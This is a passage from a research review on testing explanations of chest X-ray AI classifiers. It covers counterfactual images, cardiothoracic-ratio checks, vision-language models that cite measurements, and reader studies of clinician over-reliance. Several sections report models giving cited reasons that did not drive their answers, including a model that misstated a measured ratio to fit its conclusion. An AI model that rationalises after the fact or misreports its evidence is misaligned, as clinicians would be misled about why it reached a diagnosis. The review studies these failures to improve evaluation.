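Off-target flips can also distort the measurement, since an effusion that hides eight pixels of lung can raise the ratio by 0.02. If half of the cardiomegaly counterfactuals gained or lost an effusion of that size, the average would change by about 0.01. That is small compared with a fall of 0.14, but it would be a third of a rise of 0.03.

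The grid shows how many decisions flipped, but not how the flips relate to the markers. A simple next step would be to split the cardiomegaly counterfactuals into those where only cardiomegaly flipped and those where effusion or edema flipped as well. If the ratio changed by the same amount in both groups, the effusion and edema flips could not be responsible for the result.

### Comparisons that nobody has published

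Singla and colleagues give no marker results for the two rival generators, xGEM and CycleGAN. Results for xGEM would be especially useful because it flipped as many cardiomegaly decisions as their own explainer. If the hearts in xGEM's images also changed width, the finding would not depend on how one generator alters images. If they didn't, that would show that the classifier's decision can change without a change in heart width.

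CycleGAN often failed to flip the decision, so researchers could compare the change in CTR between the images that flipped and those that didn't. An equal change in both groups would suggest that heart width didn't make the difference. The preprint has only one example, from the same patient as the stepwise series. CycleGAN's abnormal image had a CTR of 0.22, the same as the original, and scored only 0.35, while the Singla explainer's image had a CTR of 0.34 and scored 0.98. This one case fits the idea that the heart has to widen for the decision to change.

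A test of specificity would measure both markers on both sets of counterfactuals. The recess score should change much more in images made to add or remove an effusion than in those made to change the heart, and the CTR should do the opposite. Each marker may still change somewhat in the other set, because the two conditions occur together. Real X-rays can provide a benchmark for how much. If patients with an effusion have a CTR 0.03 higher on average than patients without one, a CTR change of about 0.03 in the effusion counterfactuals would be unremarkable, but a change of 0.10 would be unexpectedly large.

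The study also does not estimate how much the measurements vary when nothing relevant has changed. The network gives the same output each time it runs on the same file, so an estimate would require a small, harmless change to the image, such as shifting it by a pixel or brightening it slightly. Comparing two frontal X-rays of one patient from the same examination would be a harder and more realistic test. If the recess score typically varies by 0.1 between such images, changes of 0.13 and 0.19 would be less convincing in any single patient, though the averages could still be sound.

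No later published study seems to have replicated either marker comparison or used the CTR or the recess score in this way on a different classifier. The closest later work is probably *Segmentor-Guided Counterfactual Fine-Tuning for Locally Coherent and Targeted Image Synthesis* (2025), which trained a generator on 61,714 X-rays from PadChest to produce a heart or lung of a chosen area. A segmentation network measured the area in the generated image, and the error was the percentage difference from the requested area. The error was highest without extra training aimed at these areas, because the request tended not to affect the image. The paper tests whether a generator follows instructions and has no classifier to explain, but it does show that a generator's response to an instruction needs to be measured.

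### A better analysis of the same images

Most of the missing analysis could be done with the existing explainer and patients. The main result should be the share of patients whose marker moved in the expected direction, reported with the average change. For 305 pairs and a share of 67%, the 95% interval would be about five percentage points either way, which is precise enough to be useful. The classifier's test images come from about 12,000 patients, with an average of four images each, so the analysis should use one image per patient or account for repeated images from the same patient. Otherwise the intervals will be too narrow.

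Threshold crossings are easier for clinicians to interpret than average changes, but counting every patient whose cardiothoracic ratio crosses 0.5 would include many trivial changes. Among cases where the ratio indicated cardiomegaly but the label didn't, Chamveha and colleagues found that 83.3% in one collection and 87.4% in the other had ratios between 0.5 and 0.6. A stricter count would include only patients whose ratio moves from below 0.45 to above 0.55, or the reverse, because Simkus and colleagues found the ratio reasonably informative outside those limits. The count should also include patients whose ratio crosses in the wrong direction.

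The paper plots the average classifier score at each of the explainer's ten settings. Plotting the marker in the same way would show whether the two change together or whether the score jumps while the heart stays the same. Plotting each patient separately before averaging would be best, since a smooth average can hide ratios that go up and down, as the edema example did. One of the ten settings also matches the X-ray's original score. The image at that setting is the rebuilt copy that the published comparison lacks, so the full series would include a control.

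Finally, the results should be reported separately for PA and AP views, because part of the 0.10 gap between real negatives and real positives may be due to the view. The explainer might also have learned to make a film look more like an AP one when adding cardiomegaly. A second classifier, trained to distinguish the two views, could test this by scoring each original and its counterfactual. If the apparent view often changed along with the diagnosis, a wider heart in the counterfactual could be a by-product of making the image look like an AP film.

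## Checking written explanations that cite measurements

Some newer systems justify a finding in words instead of a picture. Vision-language models write answers to questions about an image, and these answers may cite a measurement. *CXReasonAgent* (Lee, Yoon and Choi, 2026) shows two such models answering a question about one patient's cardiothoracic ratio (CTR). MedGemma, a medical model from Google, estimated the ratio at about 0.6 and reported an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly). Gemini 3 Flash estimated it at 0.40 and reported no cardiomegaly. Software that measured the ratio from a segmentation got 0.42.

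An answer like this needs three checks. The first is whether the stated value is correct. MedGemma's is off by 0.18, about nine times the average error of automatic measurement, while Gemini's is off by 0.02. The second is whether the conclusion follows from the value. MedGemma's conclusion follows from its incorrect value of 0.6, which is above the usual limit of 0.5, and Gemini's follows from its value of 0.40, which is below the limit.

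Finally, the value may not have influenced the answer. A model could judge a heart enlarged from its general appearance, or from a pacemaker, and then write down a ratio that fits. Gemini's answer does well on the first two checks, but those checks don't rule out this possibility. Testing for it requires an experiment that changes the value and checks whether the answer changes.

### Reference values from CheXStruct

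Checking stated values on a large scale requires a reference value for every X-ray. *CXReasonBench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2025) introduces CheXStruct, a pipeline that calculates these values for MIMIC-CXR. Its 12 tasks cover eight findings, such as cardiomegaly or a widened aorta, and four checks of image quality.

A segmentation network called CXAS, which can outline 157 structures, first marks the heart and lungs. CheXStruct then measures the heart's width at the row of pixels where it is widest, and the chest's width between the outermost lung points at or below that row. It uses these to calculate the ratio of heart width to chest width. If the chest is widest above that row, the ratio will be slightly too large. CheXStruct labels a PA view "cardiomegaly" if the ratio is above 0.5. For AP views, radiologists looked at sample images grouped by measured ratio and decided which ranges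 counted as enlarged.

The pipeline discards X-rays that it probably can't measure well. For cardiomegaly, the heart mask must agree with a bounding box from another dataset, and both sides of the lungs must be in the frame. Of 235,747 usable frontal images, 184,292 passed. A clinical expert then reviewed the masks for 100 X-rays per task and approved 1,198 of the 1,200. This suggests that large errors are rare among images that pass the filters, but an error of a few pixels is hard to see by eye.

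The labels are less certain near the limit. In the paper, 36% of the cardiomegaly images have the label "enlarged". In Lee and colleagues' October 2025 release of the data, 39% do, which is roughly 5,000 more images, although the total number of images fell by 123. The limits or the measurements probably changed slightly.

CheXStruct doesn't measure pleural effusion. Lee and colleagues left it out because CXAS outlines organs and can't detect fluid. The costophrenic angles appear only in a task about whether the X-ray shows the whole chest. The software estimates the position of each angle by finding the lowest point of the inner third of the lung, after removing the part that overlaps the diaphragm, and assuming that the angle lies a fixed proportion further down. This estimate can show that an angle is outside the picture, but not whether it is sharp or blunt.

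CXReasonBench therefore has no score for measuring the costophrenic angle and can't check a sentence such as "the angle is blunted, so there is an effusion". *CheXpercept* comes closer to checking this, because it uses masks of the disease itself instead of organ masks.

### Questioning a model one stage at a time

CXReasonBench uses these reference values to question vision-language models. It starts by asking whether the patient has cardiomegaly, with "I don't know" as an option. A model that answers yes or no then goes through four multiple-choice stages:

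1. It chooses the criterion that it used, which should be the CTR.
2. It picks the images that highlight the relevant structures, here the heart and the width of the chest.
3. It measures the ratio and selects a range, such as 0.50 to 0.52.
4. It makes a final decision. For a PA view it has to know the limit of 0.5, while for an AP view the question supplies one.

A wrong answer at any stage ends the test. The third stage checks the value, and the fourth checks whether the conclusion follows. The ranges are strict, since an error of 0.02 is normal for automatic measurement and can put a reasonable answer in the neighbouring range.

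A model that answers "I don't know" receives the X-ray with the landmarks and their coordinates marked, along with an explanation of the calculation and the limit. If it completes this guided version, it receives a new patient's X-ray without the markings. Lee and colleagues tested ten models, and the table gives results for four of them across all 12 tasks. The completion scores are percentages adjusted for the number of attempts.

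| Model | Completed, unaided | Average stage reached, unaided (of 4) | Completed, guided | Completed, new patient after guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.0 | 1.96 | 55.8 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.8 | 1.40 | 34.7 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 8.3 | 1.15 | 19.9 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 2.3 | 0.67 | 28.5 | 2.7 |

Cardiomegaly was one of the easier tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model, chose the right structures in 75% of cases, compared with 47% for the task of counting ribs to judge how deeply the patient had breathed in. With guidance, some models completed nearly all three stages for cardiomegaly on average. Given the coordinates, they could evidently divide one width by another and compare the result with a limit. Finding the edges of the heart and chest in the image seems to be harder.

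These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better. The completion rates are also low partly because one mistake ends the test, so a model that picked the wrong picture at the second stage was never asked to state a ratio.

The benchmark also asks for the measured value again at the final stage and checks whether it lies in the range the model chose earlier. Without guidance, Gemini 2.5 Pro's value was in that range 68% of the time. Most models were more consistent when guided, so Lee and colleagues conclude that models often judge by visual cues or shortcuts instead of calculating. This is plausible for Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which improved from 35% to 53%, but much less convincing for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which only reached 70%.

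### Giving the model measuring tools

If measuring is the difficult part, software can do it and pass the result to the language model, as in CXReasonAgent. The language model in this system never receives the X-ray. It chooses a CheXStruct tool based on the user's question, receives the measurement, the criterion and the resulting conclusion, and writes an answer from them. On request, the system also displays the X-ray with the measured widths drawn on it.

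To test the agent, Lee and colleagues generated 1,946 dialogues about 504 X-rays, averaging about 11 turns each. They tried six language models inside the agent and compared it with three vision-language models that took the X-rays directly as input. The agent's answers were more faithful to the reference evidence than the vision-language models' answers.

The design nearly guarantees that result, because the reference evidence and the agent's measurements both come from CheXStruct. Lee and colleagues chose this design to test whether the agent requests the right evidence and reports it correctly. Their "faithfulness" score therefore measures whether an answer agrees with CheXStruct, not whether the ratio is correct for the patient. A vision-language model that measured a heart more accurately than CheXStruct would get a lower score for it.

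Another weakness of the scoring is that Gemini 3 Flash wrote the dialogues and judged the answers, but was also one of the models tested. Ten graduate students checked 100 of the dialogues and found 98% of the reference answers correct, but they did not check Gemini's judgments of the tested models' answers.

In *CARE-X*, Ranjit, Porya and colleagues (2026) let the model see the X-ray as well. They trained CARE-X, a vision-language model for chest X-rays, but gave the measuring tools to a general-purpose one, Qwen3-VL-4B, without training it further. For cardiomegaly, one tool measures the heart, another measures the chest, and a third calculates the ratio. The limit for this ratio is 0.50 for PA views and 0.55 for AP views. The model can call tools for up to ten rounds before it has to answer, though it usually needs no more than three.

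The cardiomegaly test used 2,175 X-rays, 1,373 of them positive. Sensitivity is the share of positive images that the model labels positive, and specificity is the share of negative images that it labels negative. All results are percentages.

| Model | Input | Sensitivity | Specificity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | X-ray | 66.2 | 62.8 | 70.5 |
| Qwen3-VL | X-ray and organ outlines | 87.0 | 20.6 | 74.6 |
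| Qwen3-VL | The same, with measuring tools | 96.1 | 93.0 | 96.0 |
| MedGemma | X-ray | 97.2 | 24.8 | 80.6 |
| CARE-X | X-ray and organ outlines | 92.3 | 88.0 | 92.2 |

Ranjit and colleagues report that the tools raised specificity by 72 points, but that is relative to the version with organ outlines, which called most normal hearts enlarged. Relative to the plain X-ray, the gain is 30 points. CARE-X, which was trained on chest X-rays but had no tools, came within four points of the tool-using model on F1. The tool results also come from runs in which the model was told whether the view was AP or PA. Specificity was lower when the model had to infer the view.

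The reference labels are a bigger problem. Ranjit and colleagues decided which of the 2,175 patients had cardiomegaly by running CheXStruct's measurements on each X-ray and applying the limits of 0.50 and 0.55, rather than by asking radiologists. The tools they gave the model follow the same procedure on masks from the same segmentation network, CXAS. If CXAS draws a heart too wide, the tool and the reference label will be wrong in the same way, and the model's answer will be marked correct. A short program that called the tools and compared the ratio with the limit would score close to 100% without a language model.

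So a score of 96 shows agreement with a pipeline, not with a radiologist. Chamveha and colleagues found that the 0.5 rule often disagrees with labels taken from radiologists' reports.

The experiment is more useful for checking whether the model's conclusions follow from its values, because those values match the reference by construction. The printed percentages work out to 54 missed cases and 56 false alarms, so about 5% of the conclusions were wrong even though the model had access to the right number. In one error, the tool measured a ratio of 0.51 and the model wrote that it was at least 0.55. Ranjit and colleagues found that such errors cluster near the limit and attribute them to weak numerical reasoning. The model may instead have already classified the heart as enlarged from the image and then described the ratio to match.

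A smaller test by Ranjit and colleagues did use independent evidence. It included 122 patients from an Indian hospital network, all with enlargements or masses confirmed by CT. The tools raised the share of cases detected from 80% to 94%. However, most of these patients had an enlarged aorta, and cardiomegaly was one of several conditions that together made up less than 8% of the group. The test also included no healthy patients, so a model that labeled every X-ray abnormal would have scored 100%.

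### Whether the cited reason affects the answer

CXReasonBench includes a question about which criterion the model used, but the reply is weak evidence of how the model reached its answer. The opening question includes an instruction to use the most established criterion, and any model trained on radiology textbooks can later pick the CTR from a list, even if it based its answer on something else.

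CXReasonAgent largely avoids this difficulty. Its language model has no access to the image, so all its information about the patient's heart must come from the tool. But the tool returns the conclusion along with the ratio, and the language model may just copy that conclusion. The difficulty still applies to Qwen3-VL, which has both the image and the number.

Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, tested whether the reasons that language models cite affect their answers. Their study was about clinical decision support and did not involve X-rays or X-ray classifiers. Six models answered 150 written questions from a medical exam.

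Each model chose an answer and named the clinical concepts behind it, usually five. The researchers then removed one concept at a time from the question and asked again. If the answer changed, they counted the concept as a real cause. The score is

causal faithfulness = cited concepts whose removal changes the answer / all cited concepts

One question described a newborn with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a malformed great vessel. GPT-4o-mini cited both the facial features and the heart defect. Removing the heart defect from the question changed its answer, but removing the facial features did not. Three of its five concepts passed, for a score of 0.60.

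Across all models and questions, only 23.3% of the cited concepts changed the answer. The average score ranged from 0.13 for MiniMax to 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1. Correct answers scored lower than incorrect ones (0.212 against 0.398). Bolla and colleagues think this suggests that models often reach correct answers through shortcuts and add plausible reasons later.

A less worrying explanation is that many exam questions contain several clues to the same diagnosis. If a model uses all of them, removing any one may not change the answer, and the test will count every clue as unused. Easy questions probably have more overlapping clues, and they did have lower scores.

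Random variation could produce the same pattern. When the researchers asked the same question ten times, OpenBioLLM gave a consistent answer only 73% of the time, so much of its faithfulness score of 0.28 might come from answers that would have changed anyway. Models also tend to be less consistent when their confidence is low, which could help explain why incorrect answers scored higher. Removing an irrelevant detail and asking again would give a baseline.

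Bolla and colleagues say their method tests a model's behaviour but doesn't reveal its internal mechanism. Their 23.3% figure shouldn't be applied to statements about heart size, but the method would carry over quite easily. Researchers could leave the X-ray unchanged and alter the ratio the tool returns, for example from 0.45 to 0.58. If the model used the number, its conclusion should change to cardiomegaly. They could also keep the number fixed and substitute an X-ray showing a wider heart. A model that changed its answer only in the second case would be basing its answer on the image, not on the ratio it cited.

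## Asking clinicians to judge the explanations

Researchers use reader studies to find out whether explanations help doctors. Measurements of heart size and pleural fluid can't show this. In a reader study, clinicians look at X-rays with explanations and answer questions about them. Researchers can test whether an explanation looks right to clinicians, whether they feel they understand the model, whether they can tell when the model is wrong, and whether their own diagnoses improve.

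Success on one of these doesn't guarantee success on the others. Suppose a classifier wrongly finds cardiomegaly, and a video shows the patient's heart shrinking smoothly until the classifier changes its decision. A doctor may find the video realistic, feel that the classifier makes sense, and accept the wrong diagnosis. The explanation would get high ratings even though it led to a mistake.

### Twelve residents and six X-rays

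Singla and colleagues surveyed 12 radiology residents online about cardiomegaly. The survey used six X-rays, two picked at random from each of three ranges of the classifier score: positive (0.8 to 1), mild (0.4 to 0.6) and negative (0 to 0.2). For each X-ray, the residents gave their own diagnosis and then saw the classifier's decision without an explanation. They then saw three explanations in random order: a saliency map, a loop of two CycleGAN images, and a video from the Singla explainer in which the X-ray changed gradually from negative to positive.

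The residents rated their agreement with several statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Each average in the table comes from 72 responses, one from each resident for each X-ray.

| Statement | No explanation | Saliency map | CycleGAN | Singla explainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I understand how the AI made the assessment | 3.14 | 3.31 | 3.24 | 3.72 |
| The changes are related to cardiomegaly | – | – | 2.83 | 3.46 |
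| The images look like a chest X-ray | – | – | 4.55 | 4.24 |
| The images look like this patient's X-ray | – | – | 4.51 | 4.14 |

For understanding, only the difference between the Singla explainer and no explanation was significant (p = 0.018), so the study doesn't show that counterfactual images give a better understanding than saliency maps. The other three differences in the table were significant. CycleGAN probably did better on realism and resemblance partly because some of its images had hardly changed. One resident said they could pass for a repeat X-ray.

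The residents also chose the explanation that had helped them most, and they picked the Singla explainer in 57% of responses. The paper's results table gives a mean of 0.24 for this choice, which is probably a slip. The other three conditions have means of 0.05, 0.18 and 0.16, and the average of those three and 0.57 is 0.24.

The condition with no explanation always came first, which weakens the comparison with it. By the time the residents saw the video, they had already studied the X-ray and thought about the decision, which may have raised their ratings. The gradual video also differed from the CycleGAN loop in format, so its smoother presentation could explain some of its advantage.

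The significance test treats the 288 ratings of understanding as independent, but 12 residents gave 24 each. This could bias the p-value in either direction. Some residents rate everything higher than others do, and a paired test would be more sensitive because it removes that variation. But a resident who simply likes videos will prefer them for all six X-rays, and the test counts that preference six times. Averaging each resident's six differences and testing the 12 averages would solve this problem.

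All the residents saw the same six X-rays, so one or two unusually clear videos could have raised the average. Singla and colleagues chose the X-rays by score, without making sure that some of the predictions were wrong, and they don't report how often the residents disagreed with the classifier. We therefore can't tell from the survey whether the explanations helped anyone notice a mistake.

### What the residents wrote

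The residents also explained their answers in a few words. When they were shown no explanation, they complained in 30 responses that nothing showed how the AI had decided. But in 23 others, they said they understood because the decision was correct, or they assumed that the system reasoned as they did. One wrote, "Assume the AI measured the CT ratio and diagnosed accordingly."

Nothing in the survey indicated that the classifier measures the cardiothoracic ratio (CTR). Assumptions like this help explain why the average rating for understanding was above the midpoint of 3 even without an explanation. They also make the higher rating for counterfactuals harder to interpret, because a resident who already believes the classifier measures heart width is likely to see a video of a widening heart as confirmation.

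The comments on saliency maps were more critical. In 23 responses, residents found the maps correct but incomplete, because the maps highlighted parts of the heart but not its border or the width of the chest. By contrast, residents reported a better understanding with the Singla explainer in 33 responses and mentioned relevant changes, such as an enlarged heart, in 25.

Another 17 responses noted changes in density, display settings or other features unrelated to cardiomegaly. Singla and colleagues suggest that the classifier may have learned to associate such features with the diagnosis, and call for closer analysis. But the residents made just as many of these remarks about CycleGAN, whose training used the classifier only to sort the X-rays into two groups, so the generators may have introduced the changes. Applying only the change in density to the original X-rays and running the classifier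 again would help show whether the classifier responds to density.

These remarks may be the survey's most useful result for checking the classifier. A radiologist may immediately notice a change in density that measuring the CTR can't reveal.

### Comparing explanations with radiologists' lists

Researchers can also ask radiologists which features they look for and check whether an explanation includes them. Sadashivaiah, Yan and Hendler did this in *Explaining Chest X-ray Pathology Models using Textual Concepts* (2024) for CoCoX, a method that uses short phrases such as "increased cardiothoracic ratio" to explain a classifier.

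CoCoX starts with 192 phrases, most of them from PadChest's labels. A vision-language model trained on chest X-rays turns each phrase into a direction in its feature space by comparing a description containing the phrase with a description of a normal X-ray. Small networks translate the classifier's features into this space and back. CoCoX then adds a weighted mixture of the directions to a normal X-ray's features until the classifier's decision changes, for example to cardiomegaly. The phrases with the largest weights are the explanation.

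The reference lists came from an earlier study in which radiologists named the primary and secondary features they use for each disease. Recall is the share of the listed features that appear among the top phrases. The table gives the averages over 1,000 images for a DenseNet-121 classifier.

| Features radiologists listed | Number | Recall, top 5 phrases | Recall, top 10 phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
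| Cardiomegaly, primary | 1 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Cardiomegaly, secondary | 4 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| Pleural effusion, primary | 2 | 0.46 | 0.78 |
| Pleural effusion, secondary | 3 | 0.17 | 0.29 |

Five phrases picked at random would include any given feature only about 3% of the time, so the agreement is far better than chance. But no radiologist judged the explanations themselves, and Sadashivaiah and colleagues added any listed feature that was missing from the phrases.

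The agreement may also come more from language than from the classifier. In radiology reports, "increased cardiothoracic ratio" and "cardiomegaly" mean almost the same thing, so their directions are probably close together. When the researchers included "cardiomegaly" among the phrases and used a classifier built on the vision-language model, the word ranked first for 99% of cardiomegaly images. "Increased cardiothoracic ratio" could rank highly because it is a near-synonym, even if the classifier relied on something else.

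### Spotting wrong predictions

In *GANterfactual*, Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022) showed explanations of a pneumonia classifier to people without medical expertise. Counterfactual images led to significantly greater trust and satisfaction than two kinds of saliency map, and gave users a better mental model of the classifier. More trust is an improvement only if the classifier is right, so a study also has to include wrong predictions.

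*The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023) reports an experiment with Latent Shift, the autoencoder method of Cohen, Brooks and colleagues. Two radiologists, with 2 and 12 years of experience, looked at 240 positive predictions for six findings, including cardiomegaly and effusion. Half of the predictions were false positives. The radiologists saw each X-ray once with three saliency maps and once with an animated counterfactual and a heat map of the changes, and rated their confidence in the prediction from 1 to 5.

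A useful explanation should raise confidence in correct predictions and lower it in wrong ones. Compared with the saliency maps, the counterfactuals raised the radiologists' confidence in correct predictions by 0.15 (p = 0.01). Their confidence in false positives also rose, by 0.04, though not significantly (p = 0.57). The gap between the two therefore widened by only 0.11, with a standard error of about 0.09, estimated from the printed standard deviations. The experiment therefore doesn't clearly show that counterfactuals helped the radiologists tell correct predictions from wrong ones.

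Some individual cases were more encouraging. In one, the classifier had labeled an implanted port as a mass, which was obvious because the animation shrank the port. One radiologist also suspected from the explanations that the classifier was using a chest tube to detect a collapsed lung. For masses, confidence rose by 0.25 for correct predictions and fell by 0.15 for false positives. Cardiomegaly and effusion were not among the findings that benefited most.

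Errors in the labels may have hidden part of the benefit. A prediction counted as false if it disagreed with a label from the NIH collection, and some of those labels are probably wrong. A radiologist who rightly trusted a prediction over a wrong label would seem to have missed an error.

### When explanations make readers agree too easily

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) may be the largest test of how explanations affect X-ray diagnoses. Its 85 participants were doctors and medical students who could read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays alongside an AI's suggestions, 70% of which were correct. The suggestions came with no explanation for 20 X-rays, a saliency map for 20, a written explanation for 20, and both kinds of explanation for 20. Participants believed they were using four different AI models, but the same classifier made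 all the predictions.

The clinicians liked the written explanations best and the saliency maps least. On average, they thought the model with saliency maps was 17% less accurate than the one with written explanations. But they did not diagnose more accurately with written explanations. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy with written explanations was 6.2 points lower than with saliency maps and 7.3 points lower than with both together. The overall average hides this difference, because accuracy across all the X-rays did not differ significantly between the four conditions.

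Three radiologists had also rated how much correct clinical information each explanation contained. An explanation can be accurate in this sense even when the AI's suggestion is wrong, for example if it correctly describes a real hazy area but attributes it to the wrong disease. When the AI was wrong but the written explanation was relatively accurate, participants were 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI than when they saw no explanation. An explanation full of mistakes could be more useful in these cases, because it helped participants notice that the AI was wrong. When accurate explanations accompanied correct suggestions and inaccurate explanations accompanied wrong ones, text and a saliency map together raised accuracy by 6.3 points over no explanation.

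Kayser and colleagues registered their plans in advance and used a statistical model that allows for differences between readers and between images. Many of the individual differences they report are only just significant, so their exact sizes are uncertain. The study also didn't include counterfactual images, cardiomegaly or effusion as such. The risk still seems likely to apply to these cases, because the Singla explainer can redraw a heart as smoothly for a false positive as for a true one. A realistic video with the expected change in the CTR may therefore accompany a wrong prediction.

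Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a biased model. The Hospitalist reports that they gave 457 hospital clinicians AI predictions for nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, and that 226 of the clinicians also received explanations. According to Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), diagnostic accuracy rose by 4.4% with a standard model and its explanations but fell by 11.3% with systematically biased predictions, and explanations did not reduce the harm.

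The explanations of the biased models highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. They revealed the models' shortcuts, as faithful explanations should, but the clinicians still didn't recover from the bad advice. Hospital clinicians may be less likely than radiologists to recognise an irrelevant feature on an X-ray. Even so, it seems unsafe to assume that people will distrust a prediction just because they are shown the shortcut behind it.

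Expertise doesn't remove the problem entirely. Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues (2024) gave 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, eight X-ray cases each, six with correct advice and two with incorrect advice. Some physicians saw boxes around the important regions, and others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease. With correct advice, diagnostic accuracy was 92.8% with boxes and 85.3% with the comparison X-ray. With incorrect advice, accuracy was 23.6% and 26.1%, not a significant difference. Physicians who saw boxes agreed with the advice more quickly, whether it was right or wrong, but did not rate the boxes as significantly more useful.

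The study had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether the explanations caused the low accuracy with incorrect advice. Radiologists prepared the explanations by hand to simulate an AI system, so the study tests how people respond to explanations, not whether explanations reflect a real classifier. Paul Yi, one of the researchers, told the Radiological Society of North America that developers should consider how different forms of explanation might affect reliance on AI.

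Some more recent work omits this kind of test. In *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis*, Myronenko, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked two experienced radiologists to report on 10 cases, first without AI, then with a list of the AI's findings, and finally with its full written reasoning and a draft report. The radiologists were more confident with the reasoning, and their average time for abnormal cases fell from about 5.5 minutes without AI to 2.5 minutes.

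The radiologists had already read each case twice before they saw the reasoning, which may account for some of the time saved, and the draft report probably accounts for more. Myronenko and colleagues didn't deliberately include wrong predictions, but they asked the radiologists whether the AI had biased them towards incorrect conclusions, and the radiologists mostly said it had not. That is weak evidence, because people who have been misled usually don't know it. The participants in *Fool Me Once?* preferred the explanations that made them more likely to accept wrong advice.

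### A sounder reader study

A better study of counterfactual images would measure how well readers detect errors. Two recent studies of other AI tools use parts of a suitable design. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, doctors saw clear, subtle and negative cases in random order and answered before and after seeing the AI's annotation. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* looked for over-reliance by checking whether physicians' diagnoses matched incorrect AI suggestions. The people judging the diagnoses did not know whether the physician had used the AI.

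About a third of the predictions shown to clinicians should be wrong, including both false positives and false negatives. The correct answers could come from CT for effusions and from a panel of radiologists who measure and judge the hearts. Report labels are too unreliable for this purpose.

The study also needs predictions that are known to depend on a shortcut. Researchers could train a second classifier on X-rays in which most patients with cardiomegaly have a pacemaker and few others do. Painting out the pacemaker would show which of this classifier's scores depend on the device. Some of those predictions would still be correct. These are worth including because a clinician who checks only the diagnosis would see nothing wrong with them.

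For each X-ray, a reader would:

1. Make a diagnosis without the AI.
2. See the classifier's decision, either alone or with one explanation.
3. Rate how likely the decision is to be correct, and name the feature it seems to depend on.
4. Give a final diagnosis.

Each reader should see each X-ray only once, and different readers should see it in different conditions. This avoids the order effect in the Singla survey. Readers shouldn't know how many predictions are wrong, which classifier made them, or which explanation method the researchers developed. One group of X-rays could come with a dummy explanation, such as a video made for a different classifier. If it reassured readers as much as the real one, the reassurance would not depend on what the explanation shows about the classifier. In another condition, readers could see only the measured CTR, to test whether the video adds anything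 to it.

The main result should combine the share of wrong predictions that readers catch with the share of correct ones they reject, since a reader who distrusted everything would catch every error. An AUC calculated from the readers' ratings can do this by measuring how well they tell correct predictions from wrong ones. Comparing readers' first and final diagnoses would show whether better error detection also leads to better diagnoses. Researchers should report both results separately for shortcut-driven predictions.

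Such a study has to be much larger than the Singla survey. If readers catch half of the wrong predictions without an explanation, researchers would need about 390 independent judgments of wrong predictions in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement to 60%. In practice they would need more, because each reader judges several X-rays. *Fool Me Once?* had about 510 such judgments per condition. The Singla survey had 72 responses per condition, including those for correct predictions.

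## What agreement shows about the classifier's reasoning

An explanation agrees with clinical knowledge when, for example, the cardiothoracic ratio (CTR) rises as the classifier's decision changes to cardiomegaly. If the decision and the clinical measure change together, Singla and colleagues write, "we can conclude that the classifier considers clinically relevant information in its diagnosis prediction."

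Saying that a classifier "considers" heart width is a weak claim, because it would be true of a classifier that relied mostly on pacemakers and only slightly on heart width. In the abstract, Singla and colleagues make the stronger claim that the classifier "relied on" clinically relevant features. A hospital would probably want to know that the decisions don't depend on shortcuts such as pacemakers, which is a stronger claim still.

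Even the weakest version needs three premises, because the measurements come from images that the explainer drew:

1. The heart really is wider in the new image, and the segmenter hasn't just misplaced its border.
2. The explainer widened the heart because the classifier required it, and not out of habit.
3. The width itself raised the score, and not something that tends to vary with it, such as the X-ray view.

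If any of these premises is false, the ratio can still rise exactly as published. Measuring more patients wouldn't show whether the premises are true, because the rival explanations predict the same rise. The recess score depends on the same premises.

### Two classifiers with the same explanation

Suppose one cardiomegaly classifier responds only to heart width and another only to pacemakers. Patients with pacemakers often have enlarged hearts, so both classifiers do reasonably well on test data. A researcher trains an explainer for each.

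An X-ray shows a heart 94 pixels wide in a chest 200 pixels wide, and no pacemaker. The cardiothoracic ratio (CTR) is 0.47, and both classifiers give a score of 0.1. Each explainer then returns an image with a pacemaker and a heart 106 pixels wide, and both scores rise to 0.9. The CTR rises by 0.06 in both cases, but only one of the classifiers responded to the heart.

The Singla explainer's training could produce this result. For the pacemaker classifier, the real X-rays with high scores all show pacemakers, and many also show wide hearts. A pacemaker next to a narrow heart would look less typical of that group, so the discriminator's feedback would push the explainer towards widening the heart. The other two losses wouldn't penalise this, because the heart's width doesn't affect the score and the explainer can undo the change.

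Telling the two classifiers apart requires images that show one feature without the other. The table lists the scores for all four combinations and adds a classifier that gives a high score if it detects either feature.

| Image | Responds to heart width | Responds to pacemakers | Responds to either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow heart, no pacemaker (original) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Wide heart, pacemaker (explanation) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
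| Wide heart, no pacemaker | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Narrow heart, pacemaker | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Comparing the original with the explanation uses only the top two rows, where all three classifiers give the same scores. Removing the pacemaker from the explanation identifies the classifier that responds only to pacemakers, but not the one that responds to either feature, because the wide heart keeps its score high. To identify that classifier, the researcher has to add a pacemaker to an X-ray with a narrow heart.

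### Whether the heart really changed

Blinded hand measurements and a second segmenter trained on different data can together show whether the heart is wider. The choice of measuring network can matter a good deal, as Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) found for pleural effusion in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*. Their generator, RadCF, redraws an X-ray with a different view, age, sex or effusion status. They scored its images with six public effusion classifiers, and the share scored as having changed effusion status ranged from 32% to 47% depending on the classifier.

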